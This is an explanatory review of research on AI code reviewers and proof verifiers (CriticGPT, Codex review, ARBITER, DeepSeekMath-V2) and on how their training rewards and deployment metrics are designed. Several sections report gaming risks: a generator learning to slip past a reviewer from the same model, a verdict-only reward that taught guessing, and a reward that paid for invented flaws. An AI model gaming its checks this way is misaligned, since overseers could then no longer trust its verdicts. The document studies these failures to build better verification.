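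In another condition, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so their main contribution was to filter CriticGPT's output. These teams covered more of the severe problems than contractors working alone, but also reported more nitpicks and invented problems. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false complaints. Even so, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's (60% and 63% of the time, respectively).

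CriticGPT also found faults outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person read the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two figures don't isolate the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

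An early version of the critic gave contractors no significant advantage in judging solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors saw two programs, only one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critiques didn't help because OpenAI had sampled many programs to find correct solutions to these problems but generated only one critique for each.

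OpenAI's researchers also looked again at the difference between noticing a flaw and stating it. They trained classifiers to judge whether a contractor had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. Here the critiques contained information that the verdicts lacked, the reverse of the earlier result on summaries. Critics have an advantage because they can name several possible bugs, while the classifier gives one estimate for the whole program.

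McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a generator trained with the help of these critiques writes better code, which was the purpose of the project. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce better training data. The programs were also short, and the critic couldn't look at other files.

### When a comment is worth posting

The Codex reviewer removes that last restriction. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers discuss before merging them into a project. It can read the whole repository, meaning all of the project's files, and run code.

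When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. For example, a change to a function may look fine until the reviewer opens another file that depends on the old behaviour. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

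OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision, on the grounds that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post the findings that maximise

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

They give no values for the costs. Suppose a developer takes 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage, for example through unnecessary changes or lost trust.

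| Finding | Chance that it is real | Minutes saved if real | Value of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 0.5 | 60 | 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 |
| Doubtful bug | 0.3 | 60 | 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 |
| Doubtful but severe bug | 0.3 | 600 | 180 − 10 − 14 = 156 |
| Certain typing error in a comment | 1.0 | 5 | 5 − 10 − 0 = −5 |

The reviewer should post the first and third findings and leave out the other two. No single confidence threshold works for every finding, because a severe bug deserves a comment even when it is unlikely to be real. The typing error certainly exists but isn't worth mentioning. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a personal research notebook.

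A good explanation changes this calculation by making the comment quicker to check, so the reviewer can report bugs it is less sure of. If the reviewer includes a failing input and the check takes 2 minutes instead of 10, posting the doubtful bug is worth 18 − 2 − 14 = 2 minutes, and the reviewer should post it. For a bug that would waste an hour, the confidence needed to post falls from 37.5% to 27.5%.

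Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled several occasions when she thought a Codex comment on her own code was wrong, then investigated for an hour and found that it was right. If a check takes an hour, a finding that would save an hour saves no time overall, even if it is certain to be correct. She also said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found this hard because they had not written the code and didn't maintain it.

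The rule also requires the reviewer to estimate its own chance of being right. If it is overconfident, it will post too many comments, even if the costs are set carefully. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance of precision and recall an "opinionated guess" and let each project adjust it with written instructions.

### Reviewing code from the same model

The same model writes and reviews code in Codex, and it might learn to write code that gets past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this but cannot measure it directly, so they compare how people respond to the reviewer's comments on different kinds of code.

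The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take these rates as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. The gap could mean that its comments on Codex's code are less accurate, or that people respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

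The most worrying kind of failure is a mistake by the generator that the reviewer can't recognise, and neither percentage could reveal it. The reviewer won't comment on such a mistake, so the share of comments that lead to changes will stay the same. To detect a shared blind spot, researchers would need to know which defects the reviewer missed.

Reviews of this kind are common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that also had an AI review. In 84% of them, at least one review came from the product that had written the code. Three of the four products compared posted 58 to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on code from other products, although most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with many comments. These counts give no sign that products review their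 own code more leniently, but the study did not measure whether the comments were correct.

OpenAI also tested how much thinking the reviewer needs. Trębacz and colleagues collected bugs an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then limited the number of tokens the new reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, it found a large share of the severe bugs. More thinking mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. However, as the token limit shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex, the same model as the reviewer, than on human code.

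The test includes only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had already found. If extra thinking uncovers a new bug, someone has to check it by hand before it can be scored. The results are therefore evidence that reviewers can find known bugs with little compute, but they don't show what share of all bugs the reviewer finds.

### Different verifiers for training and for people

OpenAI does not use the Codex reviewer as the reward model that trains its code generator. The rule for posting comments helps explain why. During training, people spend almost no time checking individual findings, and a false alarm does little harm because it only makes one reward less accurate. If that harm is equivalent to losing 2 minutes, a bug worth 60 minutes should count against the program once the verifier is about 3% sure of it, whereas the verifier should be 37.5% sure before posting a comment to a developer.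 Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept an oversensitive verifier in training but want a cautious one in daily use.

A verifier used in training can also use extra details of the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often has incomplete instructions, so it has to infer the code's purpose without relying too heavily on that inference.

Using one verifier for both jobs is also risky. A generator trained against a verifier may learn to write code that the verifier scores highly, such as overly cautious code in a particular style. Trębacz and colleagues warn that these habits would frustrate users and make later reviews worse. They still check how well the deployed reviewer grades Codex's output, but they treat training the reviewer as a separate task.

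### What a change by the author measures

OpenAI reports that, across the Codex reviewer's deployment, authors change the code after 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. A change usually means that somebody took the comment seriously. The measure is practical because it requires no paid raters and comes from people who know the project.

A code change made in response to a comment doesn't establish that the comment was correct. A developer may apply a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with it, or let Codex make the change without checking the reason. A correct comment may also lead to no change, for example if the team postpones the fix. And a reviewer can score well on how often its comments lead to changes by commenting only on easy, obvious faults.

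Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied what happens to AI review comments in 341 Python projects. Of 54,713 comments by three agents, they analysed 470 that developers had answered but never marked as resolved. In 114 of these discussions, the developer had accepted the comment and usually fixed the problem. In 112, the developer defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 the agent was wrong. For example, one agent warned about an input that the code already handled four lines earlier. Unresolved comments therefore include both correct and incorrect ones, and more than nine in ten get no reply that would show which they are.

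Comments with a fix that the developer could apply directly got a positive response 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for other comments. The rate was even higher, 83.7%, for comments without any explanation, but there were only 653 of them and most concerned documentation, layout or names. Developers rarely need a reason to accept such changes, so the figure is poor evidence that explanations make them less likely to respond positively.

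Two other studies compare AI comments with human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. It counts a suggestion as adopted only if a later change to the same line was closer to the suggestion than to the original code and remained in the merged project. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers an earlier group of review tools and counts comments that led to code changes.

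| Source | What counts as a response | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% (Codex) | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% (Codex), 67.2% (Cursor), 72.9% (Copilot) | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code enters the merged project | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | A valid comment leads to a code change | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |

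The figures for Codex in the first two rows are close, but they measure different actions. The much lower figure from Zhong and colleagues doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because their test doesn't count cases where a developer agrees with a comment but fixes the bug another way, and Codex was not among the seven agents with enough data for separate analysis. Their comparison with people is more informative because it applies the same test to both. But agents attached suggested code to 57% of their reviews and people to only 21%, so people may have saved suggestions for cases where they were sure.

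### Independent tests of what reviewers miss

Another possible measure is the share of pull requests that developers merge. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only review agents had commented on, and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. In 60% of the 98 agent-reviewed requests that developers had closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a serious matter, according to a keyword-based classification.

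Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but their data don't support this. They did not score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. People may also ignore a pull request because nobody wants the change, leaving it with only automatic comments and a poor chance of being merged. A low merge rate isn't necessarily a failure of review either, since a good reviewer should stop some changes.

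To measure missed defects, researchers need a list of defects that doesn't depend on the reviewer. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. A model judged whether each AI comment raised the same concern as an expert-verified comment at the same place in the code. The paper compared the review commands of Codex and Claude Code with its own system, also called OpenCodeReview, which gives each changed file to a separate agent.

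| Reviewer and model | Comments posted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview, GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenCodeReview, Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% |

Codex posted about one comment per pull request, and Claude Code posted about thirty. Codex's low recall is partly intentional, since OpenAI designed it to report only important bugs and the benchmark also counts smaller points. But OpenCodeReview, using the same model, found three times as many of the listed problems as Codex at slightly higher precision, so avoiding false alarms doesn't fully explain Codex's low recall.

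Under the earlier assumptions, a real finding would have to save about 88 minutes for the average Codex comment to be worth posting, and more than six and a half hours for the average Claude Code comment. These estimates are too high, because the benchmark counts a useful comment as false if it isn't on the experts' list. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Several of them also helped create the benchmark, on which their system came first.

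OpenCodeReview filters its comments before posting them. A second run of the model receives only the changed lines and the proposed comments, and it deletes any comment that those lines contradict. It keeps comments that it can't disprove, since the first agent may have found evidence in another file. Li and colleagues credit this filter with much of the gain in precision, but their comparison changes the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

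*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, also found low recall. Among the AI reviewers, OpenCode found 3.9% of the problems that human reviewers had raised, Claude found 3.2%, and Codex found the fewest. Nearly a third of Codex's 446 reviews were one-sentence dismissals that didn't discuss the instructions.

Some of the longer reviews were wrong in ways a reader could easily miss. In one NVIDIA project, the developer had decided to support Python 3.12 and leave GPU support for later, but Codex recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding the GPU installation source. Both suggestions were specific and easy to apply. If a coding agent had received them directly and changed the file, they would have counted as successes under OpenAI's measure.

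## ARBITER: diagnoses backed by a failing input

ARBITER, the code verifier mentioned earlier, backs most of its rejections with evidence that a program can check. Deng and colleagues built it for competitive programming, where a program must give the right output for every input the problem allows, within set time and memory limits. ARBITER reads the problem and one program, then returns a verdict and a diagnosis. If it predicts a failure, it also returns a short Python script that prints an input on which the program should fail. The only exception is a program that doesn't compile, since it can't run on any input.

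### A bug the official tests missed

One problem from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) asks for an array of numbers that satisfies a list of constraints. A constraint might require the smallest number in some stretch of the array to be 5. One submitted program passed all the official tests, but ARBITER found a bug in how the program stores these constraints.

The program keeps the required minimum for each position in a list called `K_min`, which starts out full of zeros. Later, it takes a zero in `K_min` to mean that the position has no minimum constraint. But zero is also a legal minimum, so the program ignores any constraint that requires one. ARBITER's script prints this input:

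```
1
1 1
1 1 1 0
```

In this single test case, the array has one number, and the only constraint is that its minimum must be 0. The array `[0]` satisfies this constraint, but the program prints -1, its answer when no array works.

The diagnosis identifies the cause, which is the line that compares `K_min` with zero. As with `largest`, the failing input alone doesn't explain it.

ARBITER can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, so it tried this input on the program before submitting it. It has no access to the official tests or a reference solution, and it receives no feedback on whether its counterexample succeeded.

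ARBITER returns a script instead of the input because some inputs are enormous. Another program that had passed the official tests contained a loop whose running time grows with the square of the largest group of identical cows. ARBITER first ran thousands of small random tests and found no wrong answers. It then turned to running time, found the loop, and wrote a four-line script that prints 200,000 identical cows. The program would need 40 billion steps to process them, far more than the time limit allows.

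### What a failing input proves

An outside judge tests each counterexample in four steps:

1. It runs the script to produce the input.
2. A validator, which is a program that encodes the problem's limits, checks that the input is legal.
3. The judge runs the submitted program and a reference solution on the input.
4. A checker decides whether the submitted program's output is acceptable. Usually it compares the two outputs, but some problems have several right answers, so the checker has to test the answer itself.

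The counterexample succeeds only if the input is legal and the program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit.

Without the second step, a verifier could report a defect in a correct program by testing it on an input it was never meant to handle. The function `largest` from the start of this report returns 0 for an empty list, but that isn't a defect, because the task specified a non-empty list. People often make this mistake too. *Codehacks* (2025) collected about a million attempts by users of the contest site Codeforces to break each other's programs, and 15.4% of the inputs were illegal.

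A correct program must work on every legal input, so one failure on a legal input proves that the program has a defect, assuming the validator and the reference solution are right. A verifier that finds no failing input hasn't proved the program correct, because the program may still fail on an untested input.

Official test suites have the same limit, and they miss a fair number of wrong programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) found about 6,000 cases in one public dataset where the original tests' verdict differed from the true label. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site where users can submit inputs that break programs with full scores. When asked to find such inputs, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, broke 4.1% of 4,854 randomly chosen full-score programs within ten attempts each.

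### Rewarding the counterexample

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, with the GRPO method described earlier. The training set had 20,000 programs, 85% of them wrong. Nearly half of the wrong ones had scored at least 76 points out of 100, so they passed most of the official tests. For a wrong program, the reward builds up in steps.

| What ARBITER does | Reward | Running total |
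|---|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Supplies a script that runs | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Produces a legal input | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Breaks the program with that input | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Names the right type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The small early rewards give the model something to learn from before it can break many programs. Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00 without any evidence, since no input could prove the program correct. Breaking a program that passed the official tests earns an extra 0.10.

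ARBITER's reward does not depend on whether its diagnosis is true, although it drops by 0.05 if the diagnosis runs over 1,000 tokens. Training rewards ARBITER for finding inputs that fail, whereas CTRL rewarded its critic for successful revisions, also without checking the explanation itself.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verdict. The training reward rose, but validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to more than 70%. The model had apparently learned to guess. A verifier that rejects everything correctly judges 85% of the training programs, so it would earn an average reward of 0.85 without examining any. Under the full reward, a verifier that called every program a wrong answer and supplied no script would earn less than 0.10.

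A training set with equal numbers of right and wrong programs would also have lowered the reward from guessing, but Deng and colleagues don't report trying one. Their experiment shows that a verdict-only reward failed on this unbalanced set, not that such a reward can't work.

### Accuracy on right and wrong programs

To measure verdicts properly, a benchmark needs correct programs as well as wrong ones. UOJ-Bench, which Xu and colleagues built from the Chinese site, has 1,525 programs for models to break, all of them wrong, so a verifier could get a perfect verdict score there by rejecting everything. Deng and colleagues therefore built *USACO Judge*, which has 300 correct and 600 wrong programs for 39 problems. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs. USACO doesn't publish validators, so experienced competitors wrote one for each problem.

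The table shows verdict accuracy on the 900 USACO programs and counterexample success on all 2,125 wrong programs in the two benchmarks. The costs cover output tokens only.

| Verifier | Verdict accuracy | Counterexample success | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 65.1% | 16.10% | $0.0011 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with tools | 71.41% | 40.61% | $0.0063 |
| ARBITER | 87.41% | 62.67% | $0.0045 |
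| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 86.1% | 75.69% | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 91.9% | 81.51% | $0.29 |

Even with tools, the untrained model's verdict accuracy was barely above the 66.7% that rejecting every program would give. Training and access to tools each added more than 20 points to counterexample success, but most of the improvement in verdict accuracy came from training. ARBITER broke fewer programs than the two large commercial models, at a small fraction of their cost.

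ARBITER's main weakness is false alarms on hard problems. It rejected about a third of the correct programs from the upper USACO divisions, along with about 93% of the wrong ones.

Deng and colleagues also tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a wrong program, since a false acceptance stops revision too early. On the hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.78% to 80.98%, but the share of correct programs that ARBITER accepted fell from 76.67% to 62.86%. False acceptances fell by 15, from 46 to 31 of the 420 wrong programs, while false alarms rose by 29, from 49 to 78 of the 210 correct ones. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version.

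### Revising with a diagnosis or a counterexample

Deng and colleagues then tested which parts of ARBITER's output help a generator revise its programs. The generators were GPT-OSS-120B and the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each began with eight programs per problem and could revise each program up to eight times. All conditions used the same starting programs and differed only in the feedback. The table gives the best score out of 100 from up to eight submissions to the official judge, averaged over problems.

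| Feedback | Qwen: easy | Medium | Hard | GPT-OSS: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting programs) | 69.5 | 52.4 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| Previous code only | 93.6 | 59.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Official judge's verdict and score | 98.1 | 64.7 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| ARBITER's verdict and counterexample script | 92.5 | 65.9 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
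| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 | 69.0 | 20.1 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| All three | 95.8 | 67.7 | 19.3 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

The diagnosis helped more than the script in every column except GPT-OSS on easy problems. The same was true when the generators could make only one submission. Adding the script to the diagnosis usually lowered the score slightly. With the script but no diagnosis, Qwen did worse on easy and hard problems than when it revised with no feedback.

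The form of the counterexample may explain this. The generator received the script's source code but not the input it prints, the right answer or its own program's output, so it had to work these out. In the Seq@K coding experiments, the generator saw the input and both results for each failed test, and its success rate rose sharply. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B repaired programs much more often in ten rounds with details of the failed test than in ten independent attempts. The weak results here therefore apply to scripts and don't show that failing inputs are poor feedback in general.

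None of the conditions gave the generator ARBITER's verdict alone, so the experiment can't show how much the diagnosis adds to a bare rejection. The closest comparison is with the official judge, whose message might be "Wrong Answer at testcase 1 (Score: 0/100)". ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis led to higher scores than the judge's message in all six columns, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. But each column covers only 9 to 12 problems. ARBITER also wrote tens of thousands of tokens for each program it reviewed on the benchmarks, and the generators in the other conditions received no extra computation to compensate.

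With a single submission, most of the improvement from ARBITER probably came from its verdict, which let Qwen know when to stop revising. When Qwen revised its easy programs eight times without feedback and submitted the last version, its score fell from 69.5 to 52.4. The best of its eight versions averaged 93.6, so it had often written a good program and then made it worse. When Qwen instead submitted the first version that ARBITER accepted, it scored 90.1 with the script and 95.6 with the diagnosis.

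### The IOI 2026 case

A check that doesn't use up official submissions is especially valuable when submissions are limited. The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) had six problems worth 100 points each and allowed 50 submissions per problem. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on these problems under that limit, with two kinds of feedback.

In the ARBITER condition, the generator wrote 50 starting programs for each problem, or for each separately handled part of a problem. It revised each program until ARBITER accepted it, for at most five rounds, and submitted only the final versions to the official judge. In the other condition, the generator wrote ten starting programs per problem and submitted up to five versions of each, using the judge's responses as feedback.

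| Condition | Expected score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| ARBITER, before revision | 240.49 |
| ARBITER, after one round | 356.91 |
| ARBITER, after four rounds | 385.46 |
| Official judge's feedback | 334.6 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 361.12 |

These are expected scores, averaged over the possible choices of programs to submit. The programs Deng and colleagues actually selected scored 390.20.

The 51-point gap between the two kinds of feedback doesn't isolate the value of an explanation, because the ARBITER condition also used a different amount of computation and had at least five times as many starting programs, since its reviews used no submissions. The rise from 240 to 385 is better evidence that the revisions helped, since the starting programs and the submission limit stayed the same. However, no control had GPT-OSS-120B revise the same programs without feedback or with ARBITER's verdict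 alone.

The same generator had already reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by selecting among many programs, without any diagnoses. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the system, which grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. The two contests had different problems, so the results don't show which approach is better.

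### Selecting a program with the verdict alone

ARBITER can also be used for selection, which doesn't use its diagnoses or scripts. Deng and colleagues had ARBITER review every program in a pool, either once or eight times, then chose at random among those with the most acceptances. The table shows the chance that the chosen program was correct, for pools of 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on two coding benchmarks.

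| Method of selection | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 28.9% |
| Best earlier method | 73.7% | 34.9% |
| ARBITER, one review each | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| ARBITER, eight reviews each | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| Perfect selection | 86.3% | 50.0% |

With eight reviews, ARBITER's verdicts achieved about 92% of the possible gain over random choice on LiveCodeBench and 82% on OJBench. An earlier method, from *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), trains a model to generate inputs that distinguish good programs from bad ones. Its results are only roughly comparable with ARBITER's because they come from a different set of generated programs and a different amount of computation.

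Deng and colleagues point out that comparing two programs' outputs for the same input can show that the programs behave differently, but not which of them is wrong. ARBITER judges each program separately against the problem statement.

Although selection uses only the verdict, the failing inputs may still have helped during training. ARBITER, whose reward depended mostly on finding inputs that make programs fail, learned to judge programs well, while the verdict-only run never did.

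### Whether a working counterexample means a true diagnosis

ARBITER's training and most of its evaluation use counterexample success as a proxy for diagnosis quality. To test this proxy, three competitive programmers independently labeled 400 diagnoses of programs that GPT-OSS-120B had written in the revision experiment. They agreed on every label, judging 332 diagnoses correct (83%), 65 incorrect and three too vague to guide a repair.

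The 83% includes 169 correct diagnoses of programs that the official judge had accepted, most of which had no bug to explain. Roughly 230 diagnoses reported a bug, and 163 of those, about 71%, correctly identified one in a wrong program. The most common mistake, made 37 times, was claiming a bug in a program with full marks and failing to produce an input that confirmed it. Another 21 diagnoses discussed the runtime behavior of programs that didn't compile.

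Most of the 163 correct bug reports gave the generator something to work with.

| Most detailed information in the diagnosis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code and the correct behaviour | 88 | 54.0% |
| The faulty code and why it fails | 46 | 28.2% |
| Why the program fails, but not where | 17 | 10.4% |
| Only the symptom | 12 | 7.4% |

In one of its most detailed diagnoses, ARBITER explained that a program updated a record before reading the old value it still needed, and recommended reading the value first. In one of its least detailed, it reported that a program gave each of two positions a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2, and could only speculate about the cause. The counterexample worked in both cases, so a working counterexample doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

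Among programs that compiled, the counterexample succeeded for 71.6% of correct diagnoses and 10.3% of incorrect or vague ones. Deng and colleagues take this gap as support for using counterexample success to measure diagnosis quality.

The gap is partly a result of how the auditors assigned the labels. If ARBITER reported a bug in an officially accepted program, they marked the diagnosis correct only if a working counterexample confirmed it. The 37 claims without a working counterexample were therefore marked incorrect by definition. Excluding programs that didn't compile and wrong programs that ARBITER accepted, only seven other diagnoses were incorrect or vague, too few to estimate how often a false explanation comes with a working counterexample. The 71.6% is more informative because it shows that ARBITER often diagnosed a bug correctly but failed to produce an input that triggered it.

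UOJ-Bench provides separate evidence that finding an input that makes a program fail and understanding its bug are different skills. Xu and colleagues gave models 216 wrong programs and tested separately whether they could find a failing input and whether they could repair the code with a small change.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Broke and repaired the program | 62 | 9 |
| Only broke it | 37 | 40 |
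| Only repaired it | 42 | 12 |
| Neither | 75 | 155 |

Gemini repaired 63% of the programs it could make fail and 36% of those it couldn't, so the two abilities are related. But it repaired 42 programs without finding an input that made them fail. Xu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes recognise a familiar mistake and apply the standard fix. For example, a model may prevent a negative remainder when `a` is smaller than `b` by changing `(a-b)%m` to `(a-b+m)%m`, but fail to construct an input that produces one. A reward based on counterexamples would give almost no credit for recognising such a bug, even if the diagnosis were correct.

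## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof checker whose criticisms are checked

ARBITER could support a diagnosis with a failing input, but many errors in mathematical proofs cannot be tested this way. A faulty proof can have a true theorem as its conclusion, and a true theorem has no counterexample. Somebody has to read the criticism and decide whether it is right. In DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, a model does this in a step called meta-verification.

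### From the first wrong step to a written reason

Early step-level verifiers located errors without explaining them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A "process reward model", trained on the labels up to the first wrong step, estimates the chance that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of these chances, so a solution whose three steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.17.

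Lightman and colleagues used this score to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and got the right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. In smaller experiments with identical solutions, models trained on step labels also selected better than models trained only on whether the whole solution was right. Training on the locations of errors therefore produced a better selector, but no generator received those locations as feedback.

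In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier to write out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separate pieces of reasoning. In one word problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for the pair, but the solution gave the monthly total as $8 instead of $16. A verifier that only output a score gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier found the mistake and gave it 0.0015. Selecting solutions with the reasoning verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, although some of that gain comes from having several solutions to choose from.

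Zhang and colleagues used model-written explanations as training data. They noticed that a correct verdict was a weak sign of a good explanation, since a guess is right half the time. They improved the explanations by giving the model that wrote them a reference solution.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made error location a standard test. For each of 3,400 solutions, a model has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. One problem is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets 28 instead of 152.

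The benchmark's score, often called balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. On hard problems, a right final answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that in their hardest set, 51.8% of solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in the easiest.

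Locating errors is much harder in proofs by stronger models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 200 solutions by frontier models to recent contest problems. GPT-5 scored 89.5 for deciding whether a whole solution was correct but 69.7 for identifying the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. The two tasks used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 for identifying the first error on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

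*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026) still described finding the earliest error as difficult for strong verifiers. Developers also use the location of an error to guide revision. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks a candidate answer against the problem's conditions, then checks the reasoning claim by claim and uses the first failed claim to guide the next attempt. Tests of whether a verifier locates the error don't measure whether its stated reason is true. One benchmark used in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also requires an explanation and a correction, but the paper scores only the location.

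A verifier's written reason may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined mistakes by Qwen3-8B, a small verifier, and found that its reasoning often merely justified a verdict it already leaned towards. In one case, it repeated a wrong sum instead of recalculating it. They then changed the model's internal state just before it began to discuss each step. Pushing the state towards rejection made the verifier catch more errors but also reject more correct solutions. After the change, it recalculated the sum and explained the mistake correctly, so its leaning had shaped the explanation.

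### Full reward for an invented flaw

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a verifier to judge whole proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap gets 0.

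They trained the verifier with GRPO. Provided that the output had the right format, the first version of the reward was

*score reward = 1 − |predicted score − true score|*

Suppose the task is to prove that if *n*² is even, then *n* is even. The submitted proof sets *n* = 2*k* and concludes that *n*² = 4*k*² is even. The algebra is correct, but the argument proves the converse, so the true score is 0. The table shows how four possible analyses of this proof would fare.

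| Verifier's analysis | Predicted score | Score reward | Meta-verification score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof establishes the converse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The proof expands (2*k*)² incorrectly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these complaints | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No issues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the score reward alone, the invented complaint about the algebra earns as much as the true one.

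To remove this incentive, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict how mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported defect exists, whether the analysis describes it accurately, and whether the defects justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which produces the last column of the table. An analysis now gets no reward if all the defects it reports are false, even if its score is accurate.

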